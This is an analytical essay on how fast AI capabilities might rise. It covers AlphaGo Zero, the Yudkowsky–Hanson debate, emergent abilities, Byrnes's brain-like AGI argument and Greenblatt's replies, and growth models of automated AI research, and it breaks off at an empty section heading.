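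AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a Go position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before every move in a training game, the program uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. This search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. After each game, training adjusts the network so that its first guesses are closer to what the search found and its estimates are closer to the actual result. The next round of searches then starts from better guesses and finds even better moves.

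Training reduces this quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's estimate of it. The search's move probabilities are π, and the network's are p. The last term discourages large parameters. Suppose the network gives a move a 30% probability and estimates v at 0.2, but the search gives the move 60% and the player goes on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Training will raise v towards 1 and the move's probability towards 60%.

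After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was better than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind had trained that earlier version over several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat it 100–0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days. According to Discover, a science magazine, the larger network took 21 days to pass AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games out of 60 against the best human players. After the full 40 days, it beat Master by 89 games to 11.

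| Program | What it learned from | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Human data and features, with Zero's algorithm | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | Self-play alone | 5,185 |

A gap of 200 points on this scale means that the better program wins about 75% of games.

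Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge and specialised parts from many companies to prevent rapid gains by one project. Yet one laboratory discarded centuries of human knowledge of Go and built a stronger player with a simpler program. Within about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human. Yudkowsky stressed that this happened without any recursive self-improvement. He hadn't predicted such fast progress and had lost money betting against it.

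Hanson replied that computer scientists have long had simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as programs that sort lists and linear regression, which often makes better predictions. He considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool. He had argued that strong, broad systems need complicated combinations of many tools, so finding the last one wouldn't let its inventors overtake the world. He had never claimed that nobody would find another simple, general tool. He also thought that progress averaged over all fields had been slow, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries.

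The ratings partly support Yudkowsky. Master used the same kind of network and algorithm as Zero but also learned from human data, and it was 1,119 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee. Zero was only another 327 points stronger than Master. Most of the gain therefore came from a better design, which he had said would matter. Discarding human knowledge mattered less, although it is remarkable that doing so didn't hurt.

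But Go suits this method unusually well. The program played about 19 games a second for three days, and it could work out the winner of each from the rules. Biologists can't test drugs that quickly. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply, pointing out that humans needed centuries to learn Go even though they could practise it freely too. This comparison is evidence that AI can learn much faster than people in areas where a computer can generate and score the practice. Those areas include Go, much of mathematics and a good deal of programming, but not the parts of science where experiments take months.

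The speed of AlphaGo Zero's training is also weaker evidence for a jump than it seems. Silver and colleagues found that its play improved smoothly throughout training, and Christiano's argument is about the gap between one finished system and the next. AI Impacts considers the later AlphaZero, which learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, and asks whether anyone had been trying hard to build one system for several games. If no one had, a jump in how well one system plays several games is little evidence of what to expect in a field where companies are competing.

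In the discussion under Hanson's reply, one reader who leaned towards his view said they would change their mind if AI systems became steadily more capable over a long period without becoming more complicated. Large language models have come fairly close to this. Developers have used similar basic designs at very different sizes, and the larger models can do far more.

Yudkowsky has since said that systems needed even less complexity to generalise than he had argued. He also concluded that if enlarging a model is enough to take it to human level or somewhat above, without recursive self-improvement, people might spend some time with interesting systems that aren't yet superintelligent. This conclusion makes a hard take-off less likely.

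### One simple algorithm

AlphaGo Zero made it easier to believe that intelligence as a whole might depend on a single simple idea. AI Impacts sets out the argument that people tend to find simple things in a few steps, so each step should bring a lot of progress if the thing is valuable. Evolution seems to have found human intelligence fairly quickly, which suggests that it's simple. Some people also think that the kinds of thinking used in Go are nearly all that's needed for a large class of intellectual work, if a system can also navigate different situations.

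Whether a jump is likely depends on whether researchers already have the algorithm. If they don't, discovering it could produce a jump. If deep learning is the algorithm, researchers mostly need to get enough hardware and make adjustments, which would normally bring steady progress. The argument for a jump therefore depends mainly on an undiscovered insight. The human cortex is some evidence that one exists, but it doesn't show researchers how to find it.

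AI Impacts answers that large discontinuities are rare even though people have invented many simple things. Supporters of the argument would have to show that intelligence is simple even compared with other simple inventions, and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is a discouraging example for the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares note that it wasn't much better than competing designs on some graphs, though they emphasise how much more useful AI became in practice.

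Ngo replies that in machine learning, a new idea may be worth more when there is more computing power to use with it, so an idea that researchers miss for years could have a much larger effect when they find it. If a new method raised the exponent in Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law from 0.05 to 0.06, for example, its loss would be about 7% lower than the old method's after a thousandfold increase in compute, and 13% lower after a millionfold increase.

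If compute kept growing at its recent rate of 4.5-fold a year, the old method would achieve the same reductions in about 11 and 22 months. So a late discovery would double the jump in this example, but it would be worth less than two years of ordinary growth in compute. An insight that produced a hard take-off by itself would have to be much better than this, or improve something that the loss doesn't measure.

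### Uneven skills

A jump could also happen without a new algorithm. AI systems are much better at some skills than others, but a job usually requires a minimum level in every skill it uses. By the time a system reaches that level in its worst skill, it will probably be far better than people at its best ones. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars. When they become safe enough for all conditions, they may already be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so cycling could suddenly become safer when they replace human drivers.

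Suppose a research job needs five skills and an ordinary researcher scores 100 in each. An AI scores 400, 300, 250, 150 and 60. It can't do the job alone because it scores only 60 in the last skill. A new version raises that score to 100 and leaves the others unchanged. The change is small, but its developer can now run an independent researcher that matches a person in one skill and scores up to four times as high in the others.

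This picture fits today's language models well. They store more facts than any person knows and write code quickly, but they have had trouble retaining new information from one week to the next. The same developers are working on both their strengths and their weaknesses, so closing the last gap might not require a major discovery.

AI Impacts replies that the same thing should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. It adds that people don't have to wait for a complete replacement. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars won't make navigation suddenly better. In the research example, a person could supply the skill in which the AI scores 60, and the company would get much of the benefit early. Ngo notes that animals can't fill in for a missing skill this way. Each animal has to be good enough at everything to survive, which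 is another reason that evolution may be a bad guide to AI.

Speed is an exception, as AI Impacts acknowledges. A human who is still steering a car can't use its computer's fast reactions. Removing the person can speed up the whole task a great deal, as with Branwen's trading program, but only if people cause most of the delay. The argument from uneven skills is therefore convincing only for such tasks.

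A company that sees such a threshold coming will also spend money to reach it early. AI Impacts imagines that a gun becomes a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel slightly faster than 500 metres per second. Gunmakers would be willing to pay almost a hundred times as much to build one that fast, so the first one would be far better but also far more expensive, and its value for money needn't jump much. This should apply to AI researchers too, as long as companies can tell which weakness is holding their systems back. Early spending does less to smooth out a gain that nobody expects.

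### Abilities that appear with size

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported what looked like thresholds in language models. *Emergence* (2025) quotes their definition of an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Typically, models up to a certain size did no better than guessing, while larger ones did much better. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian among the examples. It also cites a 2022 warning by Deep Ganguli and colleagues that dangerous abilities might appear just as unpredictably.

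In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a measure such as exact match gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. When researchers instead measure the probability the model gives each correct piece of text, the improvement is often smooth.

Suppose a task has ten steps, each with the same chance of success, and one mistake ruins the result. A model with 90% accuracy per step completes the task about 35% of the time (0.9^10). At 99% accuracy, it completes the task about 90% of the time (0.99^10).

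| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 80% | 11% | almost never |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Anyone who looked only at the 100-step task would see nothing happen as accuracy rose from 50% to 90%, and would then be astonished.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general rule that the pass rate on a test is P(Z > τ), the probability that a model's underlying score Z is above the required level τ. Suppose the score varies from question to question in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. If the average score rises steadily from two points below the required level to two points above it, the pass rate rises from 2% to 98%, with most of the improvement in the middle.

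Schaeffer and colleagues' finding makes such jumps easier to predict, but they can still matter. A customer who needs a ten-digit account number has no use for nine correct digits. The success rate on the whole task is often the measure that matters, and it does rise abruptly. Researchers can predict the rise by tracking the accuracy of each step, provided they know which steps the task involves and how accurate a model has to be.

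Later work has found some jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a study by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their loss instead of their size. They concluded that certain abilities appear only when the loss falls to a threshold, and that this threshold remains with continuous metrics.

An ability could develop quickly at a tipping point in loss. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, loss falls about 7% a year under Kaplan and colleagues' simple law. An ability that developed fully during a 2% fall would therefore take a little over three months. That is as fast as a hard take-off, but nobody has shown that general intelligence behaves like a single ability.

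Another explanation for supposedly emergent abilities is in-context learning, a model's ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* reports that Lu and colleagues attribute these abilities to a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) says that in-context learning improves predictably, and that larger models also respond better to training in following instructions. This partly explains emergence but doesn't entirely remove the worry about a sudden jump, because a general skill that makes many tasks possible at once is somewhat like what Yudkowsky thinks happened to our ancestors. One difference is that researchers can observe in-context learning as it improves.

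Some researchers compare these changes to phase transitions, such as water freezing. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities even in very small models. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* reports results consistent with such transitions but covers too few models to settle the matter.

*From Approximation to Emergence* proposes a stricter test. A claimed jump should still appear when researchers change the metric, the prompt or the subset of questions. Researchers should also look for the mechanism inside the network, for example by disabling the part that seems responsible and checking whether the ability disappears. Few claims about large models have met this standard, so it's reasonable to believe in some sudden abilities while doubting most of the dramatic examples from 2022.

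The arithmetic of long tasks matters more for take-off than any of those examples, because AI research consists of long tasks. A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 690. This improvement requires eliminating nine out of ten mistakes, which would normally take a series of better models but not a new theory of intelligence. It could also happen in a single version if the model learned to catch nine out of ten of its own mistakes before they did any harm.

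## Could a new learning algorithm suddenly overtake today's models?

Most arguments for a sudden jump in general intelligence depend on an insight that nobody has had yet. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks this insight is the human brain's learning algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that somebody will eventually reinvent this algorithm or work it out from neuroscience, and that superintelligence will follow very soon after.

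Byrnes calls the result brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence). It would copy the brain's way of learning, whereas a whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain. It would still be machine learning, because it would adjust its parameters through experience. A hard take-off caused by brain-like AGI would therefore be a result of machine learning, though the algorithm would be very different from the one behind today's language models.

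### The evidence from the brain

Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text. Imitation makes them capable quickly, but he thinks it also limits them to what people already know. Children can go beyond the language around them. For example, deaf children in Nicaragua who had no shared sign language created one with its own grammar. Byrnes doubts that a language model trained without any grammatical text would ever do the same.

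A commenter on the essay responded with a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which simple AI agents developed a basic language to help each other complete tasks, without any human text to learn from. But those agents learned from rewards for success, so the experiment doesn't contradict Byrnes's claim about imitation.

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It contains about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He believes it starts out more or less random and learns almost everything with one algorithm. Like Yudkowsky, he argues that the brain's design must be fairly simple because the genome is small. People invented farming, computers and rockets with this one design.

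People also learn new jobs without anyone redesigning their brains. Someone who takes the controls of an unfamiliar robot gets much better at using it within a few hours. Byrnes expects that a company that wanted a language model to run a restaurant would collect files from successful restaurants or build a simulated one for practice, whereas brain-like AGI would learn the job without that preparation.

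Other commenters doubted that the cortex has what today's models lack. One cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who believes machine learning has already discovered many of the cortex's secrets. The same commenter noted that several newer network designs match the transformer but don't beat it by much, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another, who had modelled a deeper part of the brain, thought language models might mainly lack equivalents of such deeper regions. If so, developers could add them to existing models.

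Nobody knows how the cortex works, so neither side can prove its case. The brain learns from far less text than today's models use, so such learning is possible, but the brain's algorithm may be too complex to discover all at once.

### From irrelevant to superintelligent

Byrnes expects the new algorithm to be hard to develop, with most of the work coming before it does anything impressive, because a system that can't imitate people has to build its understanding from nothing. He compares it to AlphaZero, which also started from scratch. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human was hard, but going from there to superhuman play took little extra work.

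He offers several numbers, all of them guesses:

| | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Hardware to train and run a human-level system | About one consumer graphics card |
| Research between the first impressive results and superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Time from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence | 0 to 2 years |
| Time until the new algorithm arrives | Probably 5 to 25 years |

A team of 30 could do 30 person-years of research in one year. By contrast, Byrnes says, language models in the scenario *AI 2027* cross the same capability gap only after millions of person-years of research.

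The hardware guess would mean training with less than a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^22 operations. That is a fiftieth of Cotra's estimate for a human lifetime. Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips in practice. If each performs 10^15 operations per second, training would take about 23 days, close to his guess of a couple of weeks. But if Cotra's lifetime figure is right and the new algorithm is only as efficient as the brain, the same chips would need more than three years.

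Once a system reaches human level, its developers could make it bigger, run it faster and copy it. Byrnes imagines a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, thinking at high speed and sharing what they learn. If the copies knew nothing about cryptocurrency, they could study it for a day and understand it better than any human expert.

Byrnes's two years begin when the new method still seems irrelevant, so the rise from human level to superintelligence would take only part of that time. If that rise alone took two years, it would be too slow for a hard take-off. At the low end of his range, a single training run passes both human level and superintelligence within about a week. The developers could deliberately slow down, but he expects this to gain them months at best.

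### Why it needs no self-improvement

Many people who expect a hard take-off think AI will cause it by speeding up AI research. On this view, in terms of Bostrom's relation, improvements become harder to find, but the effort put into finding them grows faster than the difficulty. Byrnes instead expects improvements to become much easier to find once researchers have the right algorithm.

By Bostrom's relation, a laboratory with 100 researchers gains two points a month if each point of improvement takes 50 researcher-months. To gain 200 points a month without a new algorithm, it would need the equivalent of 10,000 researchers. If a new algorithm cut the work per point to half a researcher-month, the original 100 could reach that rate.

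Byrnes accepts that recursive self-improvement could shorten the rise further, but he disagrees with Yudkowsky about its importance. He argues that by the time an AI is brilliant at AI research, it will also be brilliant at most other things, so the dangerous change will already have happened.

This route would also give the world little warning. A language-model company needs customers to help pay for its next model, but a group using ten chips wouldn't, so its engineers could improve the system instead of turning it into a product. Byrnes therefore expects superintelligence to appear in a world much like today's, without years of rapid economic growth beforehand.

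### Objections Byrnes anticipated

One objection is that if such a powerful algorithm existed, somebody would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely get overlooked for long, but he gives some exceptions. People took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases, and baseball players only widely adopted a better-shaped bat in 2025. These examples are weak, though, because no company was spending billions of dollars on either problem.

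His mathematical example is better. Nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, even though a proof would bring a million dollars and lasting fame. The proof might still turn out to be short. A problem can stay unsolved because the key idea is hard to find, even if it is easy to use afterwards.

Language models might also reach superintelligence before any other method matters. Byrnes believes they will never reach it, whatever training or software their developers add, but he doesn't argue for this in the essay. He says he could be wrong and that the answer should become clear quite soon.

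A third objection is that a new method would be just another kind of machine learning, so past trends should continue. Byrnes replies that learning algorithms can differ enormously. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that transformers and an older network design improved differently with scale. This shows that the trend can depend on the algorithm, but a new algorithm might change it only slightly.

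Finally, language models might discover the new algorithm themselves. Byrnes expects them to help roughly as much as a search engine or a good programming tool. Even if they did nearly all the work, he says, the world would still have to deal with whatever they discovered. But models able to make such a discovery could probably transform much of science first, so superintelligence wouldn't arrive in a world like today's.

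### Would a weaker version come first?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the most detailed reply under Byrnes's essay. He expects AI capabilities to rise fairly continuously even if language models turn out to be the wrong method, because somebody should have an inefficient version of the new algorithm before anyone has an efficient one. More than a year before a single graphics card is enough to train a superintelligence, he expects someone to use a much larger cluster to train a system that can automate big parts of AI research.

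Greenblatt doesn't think an algorithm with a simple core would necessarily improve quickly. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, but developers still needed years to make them as good as they are. He also thinks developers could combine the new algorithm with imitation of human text, which would make it useful sooner.

Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. A mechanism that made her repeat his words in similar situations would make it harder for her to understand them. Greenblatt replies that language models don't just repeat what they read. Training on miscellaneous programs, for instance, makes them better at many other kinds of programming.

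Another commenter argued that the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separately useful ideas, because evolution works in small steps and each step usually has to be useful. If there are 20 such ideas, researchers might find ten, build a mediocre or very expensive general system, and then spend years looking for the rest. Somebody else replied that people copying a finished steam engine might add the parts in a different order from its inventors, and the engine might not run until they added the last one.

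Byrnes answers that a partly finished system might be useful to an animal but still be worse than existing language models at everything it can do, so most people would ignore it until it was nearly complete. This makes sudden attention likely, but it is a weaker argument for sudden progress, since the researchers could watch the system improve.

Greenblatt also answers Byrnes's challenge to name the bottleneck that would slow everything down. He suggests that matching the best experts might at first require 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning, and that making the new algorithm more efficient would take time.

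Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes estimates that the computation language models need for a given performance falls by a factor of roughly three or four a year. At threefold a year, a 1,000-fold reduction takes a little over six years.

Byrnes argues that this rate wouldn't apply to brain-like AGI, because much of the improvement comes from language models' dependence on data and computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* partly supports him, because it says that "algorithmic progress" usually includes better data and is probably a slightly misleading name. A system that doesn't learn by imitating text would gain little from better text. But it might need better things to practise on, and those would also take time to build.

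### How much more computing power?

Greenblatt examined the comparison with Go more closely. He measured the gap between a skilled player and a strongly superhuman program in standard deviations, a unit of how much people's abilities vary. He put the skilled player at two standard deviations above average, better than about 98% of players, and the program at about 7.5. He estimated that crossing this gap would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

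Intellectual work in general may improve more slowly. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt (2025) expects AI that already matches the best people to improve by roughly 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation. At that rate, a gap of 5.5 standard deviations would require about a 38,000-fold increase.

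But a large enough company could provide much of that increase quickly. If it took an algorithm developed on ten chips and ran it on 100,000, it would have 10,000 times as much computing power, far more than 300 times. At 1.2 standard deviations for each factor of ten, that would cover 4.8 of the 5.5 standard deviations. The algorithm might not use so many chips efficiently, but existing data centres still make a hard take-off easier if the new method begins small. Greenblatt's gradual rise requires researchers to use large clusters while the method is still weak.

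He put about a 3% chance on the full scenario of a small team in a basement. In that scenario, a team with less computing power than 32 data-centre chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group builds powerful AI. He called this estimate unstable and said he might go slightly higher in a real forecast. He gave a 10% chance to a less extreme event, a jump equal to at least two years of AI progress that happens before AI can fully automate AI research.

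Greenblatt also treats the recent boom in AI investment as evidence against Byrnes. A gradual take-off predicts heavy spending on useful but limited systems, while Byrnes's picture makes no prediction about it. Greenblatt thinks the boom favours a gradual take-off by about two to one. By that estimate, someone who had given Byrnes's picture a 50% chance should now give it 33%, and someone who had given it 90% should still give it 82%.

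### Can language models keep learning?

Byrnes's argument depends on language models having a limit that more training won't remove. In 2026 he said more about what he thinks this limit is. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it can work with new information only in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once.

*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), also by Byrnes, argues that imitation can't solve this problem. Suppose a model reads records of thousands of people learning chess. To predict how a new student will play after a year of lessons, it would have to work out a year of changes in that student's brain. Reading more records wouldn't give it a working copy of the process that caused those changes.

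Developers could instead write software that keeps updating the model's parameters. A commenter imagined a million copies of a model each working for a week, after which the developer trains a successor on their experience, much as each human generation teaches the next. Byrnes expects such a system to learn some of its own mistakes as facts, make more mistakes based on them, and eventually get worse. Another commenter replied that experiments and human reviewers could remove many of the errors before the model learns them.

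This reply is convincing when a model's output is easy to check. If a model writes a program, a computer can test it before anyone uses it for training. The reply is less convincing for a new scientific theory or a business plan, because a mistake may not show for years.

Developers already train models by trial and error on problems with answers a computer can check. *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), another of Byrnes's posts, argues that this reinforcement learning (RL) contributes much less than imitation does. One reason is that it provides little information. If a model writes 10,000 words and learns only whether its answer was right, it gets at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. By contrast, imitating 10,000 words of human text teaches it something about nearly every word.

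In a February 2026 interview, Byrnes mentioned research suggesting that a model without reinforcement learning usually finds the same answers as a model with it, if it gets a thousand attempts. Picking one answer from a thousand takes only about ten bits of information, but even that can be valuable if a task has several steps. Three steps that each succeed once in a thousand attempts will all succeed only once in a billion, so reinforcement learning that makes each step reliable makes an almost impossible task easy. In a 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues also found cases where reinforcement learning created new abilities.

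### What language models did next

By the time of that interview, language models could do long programming jobs with little help. Byrnes said that, if forced to guess beforehand, he probably wouldn't have expected them to become so powerful. He also stopped using the word "plateau" and now expected language models to keep improving at many things, while remaining worse than people at building new ideas on top of other new ideas for months or years.

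METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the longest tasks the model can complete at a stated success rate. At a 50% success rate, METR measured a time horizon of about three and a half hours for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. By spring 2026, it had measured at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was about the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably test.

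This is evidence against the prediction that language models would stop improving at short tasks. It is less direct evidence against Byrnes's revised claim, because many programming jobs resemble the enormous amount of code the models trained on. He says the same about Olympiad mathematics, where people have published tens of thousands of problems that use a limited number of techniques.

Resemblance is a vague explanation, though, because almost any new problem resembles old ones in some way. Most human work also consists of applying known methods to slightly new cases. A system can be useful in research without inventing things the way people do. AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication method was new, even if its language models reached it by proposing many familiar kinds of change.

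Byrnes suggested fairer tests. He doubts that a language model could learn to control a strangely shaped robot from a month of practice without reinforcement learning. He also thinks a programmer who had spent a year inventing an unusual private language would use it better than a model that had never seen it. These tasks depend more on learning than on prior knowledge, but even a model that failed both could do much economically important work.

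### Other doubts about language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued for years that language models won't reach human-level intelligence. Alliancy, a French business magazine, reported in September 2026 that he still considered them "not a viable path" to it. He wants to build systems that learn how the world works by predicting a simplified version of what will happen. For example, a system watching a car approach a corner should predict that the car will turn, without trying to predict how every leaf on the trees behind it will move.

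LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the eyes send the brain roughly two million bytes a second. The child has therefore seen about 10^14 bytes of data, similar to the amount of text used to train a large language model. But much of what a child sees is repetitive, and children born blind still become intelligent, so the total can't be a good measure of how much data intelligence requires.

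He also argued that a language model's small errors multiply as its answer gets longer. This argument is much less convincing than it was in 2023, because models have learned to notice and correct many of their mistakes, and METR has found that they can complete longer tasks.

Many researchers shared LeCun's general doubt in early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey that March in which 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The survey came before most of the recent progress in long tasks. The question also left open what counts as a current approach, since developers keep changing their training methods as they scale up.

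People who doubt language models do not necessarily expect a hard take-off. LeCun expects a new approach to develop gradually. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the writer Dwarkesh Patel argues that models create limited economic value mainly because they lack important abilities, not because companies are slow to adopt them. He borrows an argument from Byrnes that skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly, so truly human-like AI should too. He expects such AI within a decade or two, but that timeline implies little about how quickly it would then improve.

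Several new companies are working on other learning methods. LeCun left Meta and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence to work on his approach. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn mainly from their own experience. Flapping Airplanes, which launched in early 2026, is trying to build models that learn from much less data.

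Investors gave LeCun's company about $1 billion and Flapping Airplanes $180 million before either had a successful product. Byrnes expected new methods to attract little money or attention until they could do something language models couldn't, so these investments are some evidence against his view that the discovery would be made in obscurity. They also make it more likely that a new method would get a large computing cluster early, as Greenblatt expects. But a well-funded laboratory could still make a sudden discovery, and it could scale it up faster than a small team with little money could.

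### Would the trend continue?

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), argues that needing a new method wouldn't necessarily delay general intelligence by much. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for estimating how long a situation will continue from how long it has already lasted. If the last comparable breakthrough was *a* years ago, the chance of waiting more than *t* years for the next one is:

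P = a / (a + t)

Transformers appeared nine years before he wrote, so there is an even chance of an equally important invention within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, was 16 years old by then, which gives a 25% chance of something comparable within a little over five years.

The answer depends heavily on which breakthrough you count from. Alexander's list also includes the 2024 method of having models reason at length before answering. Counting from that would give a 25% chance of another breakthrough like it within eight months. The rule is a good reason not to assume that a new algorithm must be decades away, but it can't give a reliable date.

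Alexander also expects a new method to continue the existing trend. He thinks laboratories will keep scaling language models as long as that works. If scaling stops working, they will test the alternatives they already have, find one that works, and continue from roughly where language models stopped.

That transition would be gradual, but another of his points implies it could be faster. ChatGPT arrived five years after the transformer, and he attributes most of the delay to scaling up. A new method could use data centres that companies have already built. If it improves with scale much faster than language models do, the same growth could take a few months instead of five years.

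### What would count as evidence?

Byrnes expects almost no warning, so the lack of an impressive brain-like system is only weak evidence against his view. Much stronger evidence for it would be a system that learned an unfamiliar game, an unfamiliar language or how to control an unfamiliar robot about as quickly as a person, without imitating huge amounts of human text. That system would be evidence for a *sudden* change if the same design had recently been nearly useless, and if a little more research or computing power made it far better than people at many tasks.

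A sudden change would seem less likely if a new method spent years as a mediocre product, needed a large cluster even for ordinary tasks, or improved language models gradually. Researchers could measure how much more computation the method needed to go from an average person's ability to an expert's. If each step in ability took ten times as much computation as the last, even after the easy improvements had been made, data centres would run out of spare capacity before the method got far beyond people.

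Language models can also provide evidence about whether a new algorithm is needed. A model could spend six months on a field that people had barely studied, developing its own concepts and recording what it learned without people choosing what it should remember. If it could then solve problems that a fresh copy couldn't, the limit Byrnes proposes would look doubtful. If models instead kept improving at week-long jobs but gained nothing from months of experience, his case for a different algorithm would be stronger. His case for a hard take-off would still depend on how quickly that algorithm improved.

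## Could machine learning speed up its own development into a hard take-off?

A brain-like algorithm might cause a hard take-off without doing any AI research itself, if people found it easy enough to improve. The more common prediction is that developers will keep building roughly the systems they build now, with no new algorithm, and those systems will take over the research that improves them. Progress would then accelerate until years' worth took months. AI companies say their models already write most of their code, so part of this has begun. Whether it leads to a hard take-off depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

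### How the loop works

Suppose a company can run a million copies of a model that is as good at AI research as its human staff. Some of the copies find a way to run the model with half the computation, so the same chips can now run two million copies. Others find a better training method, and the company uses it to train a model that makes better decisions. Two million copies of the new model then look for further improvements.

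*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this software loop because a company can deploy a better program almost at once, whereas new chips usually take years. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

They also estimate how large the automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens, or pieces of text, each day. In a test of AI research skills, models generated about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level models will cost no more to run than today's and that OpenAI will use none of its chips to serve paying customers.

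A seed AI could rewrite its own code directly, but nobody knows how to rewrite a language model's parameters to make it smarter. A model has to improve its successor indirectly, by changing the training code, the data or the practice problems, and the company then has to train a model to find out whether the change helped. Chips and time therefore limit this process much more than they would limit a seed AI.

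AI could also design better chips and help to build more of them. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, treats chip design and chip production as separate feedback loops. These would probably start more slowly than the software loop, but they could continue after software improvements ran out.

### A simple growth model

Most attempts to work out how fast the software loop would run use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general. Let A be the level of software and L the amount of research labour. Then:

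growth rate of A = constant × L^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the pace of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling them raises the pace by only 41%, because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the pace halves every time software becomes twice as good.

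While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, L grows with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting A in place of L gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

The pace now rises as software improves if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, stays steady if it is 1, and slows down if it is below 1.

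Suppose λ is 1 and software is improving threefold a year at the moment of full automation. If r is 1.5, then β is about 0.67 and the pace of improvement grows in proportion to the cube root of A. After about 2.5 years, software is 1,000 times as good and improving ten times as fast. If r is 0.7, the pace falls by roughly half in two years.

| Years after full automation | Software level if r = 0.7 | If r = 1 | If r = 1.5 |
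|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 9 | 52 |
| 2.5 | 6.1 | 16 | 1,700 |

The three cases look quite similar for the first year, so an accelerating loop might be hard to recognise until it was moving very fast. With r at 1.5, the formula gives an infinite level of software after about 2.7 years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this. The formula would stop being accurate before then, and the dispute is about how much software would improve first.

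The model leaves out shortages of data and of computing power for experiments. It assumes that AI can do every part of the research and that each improvement starts helping immediately. It also treats software as a single quantity, A. Ord points out that A usually measures efficiency, so the model strictly describes a growing amount of AI labour, not growing intelligence. It could therefore underestimate how fast AI would improve, since even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not be able to do the work of one genius.

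### How large is r?

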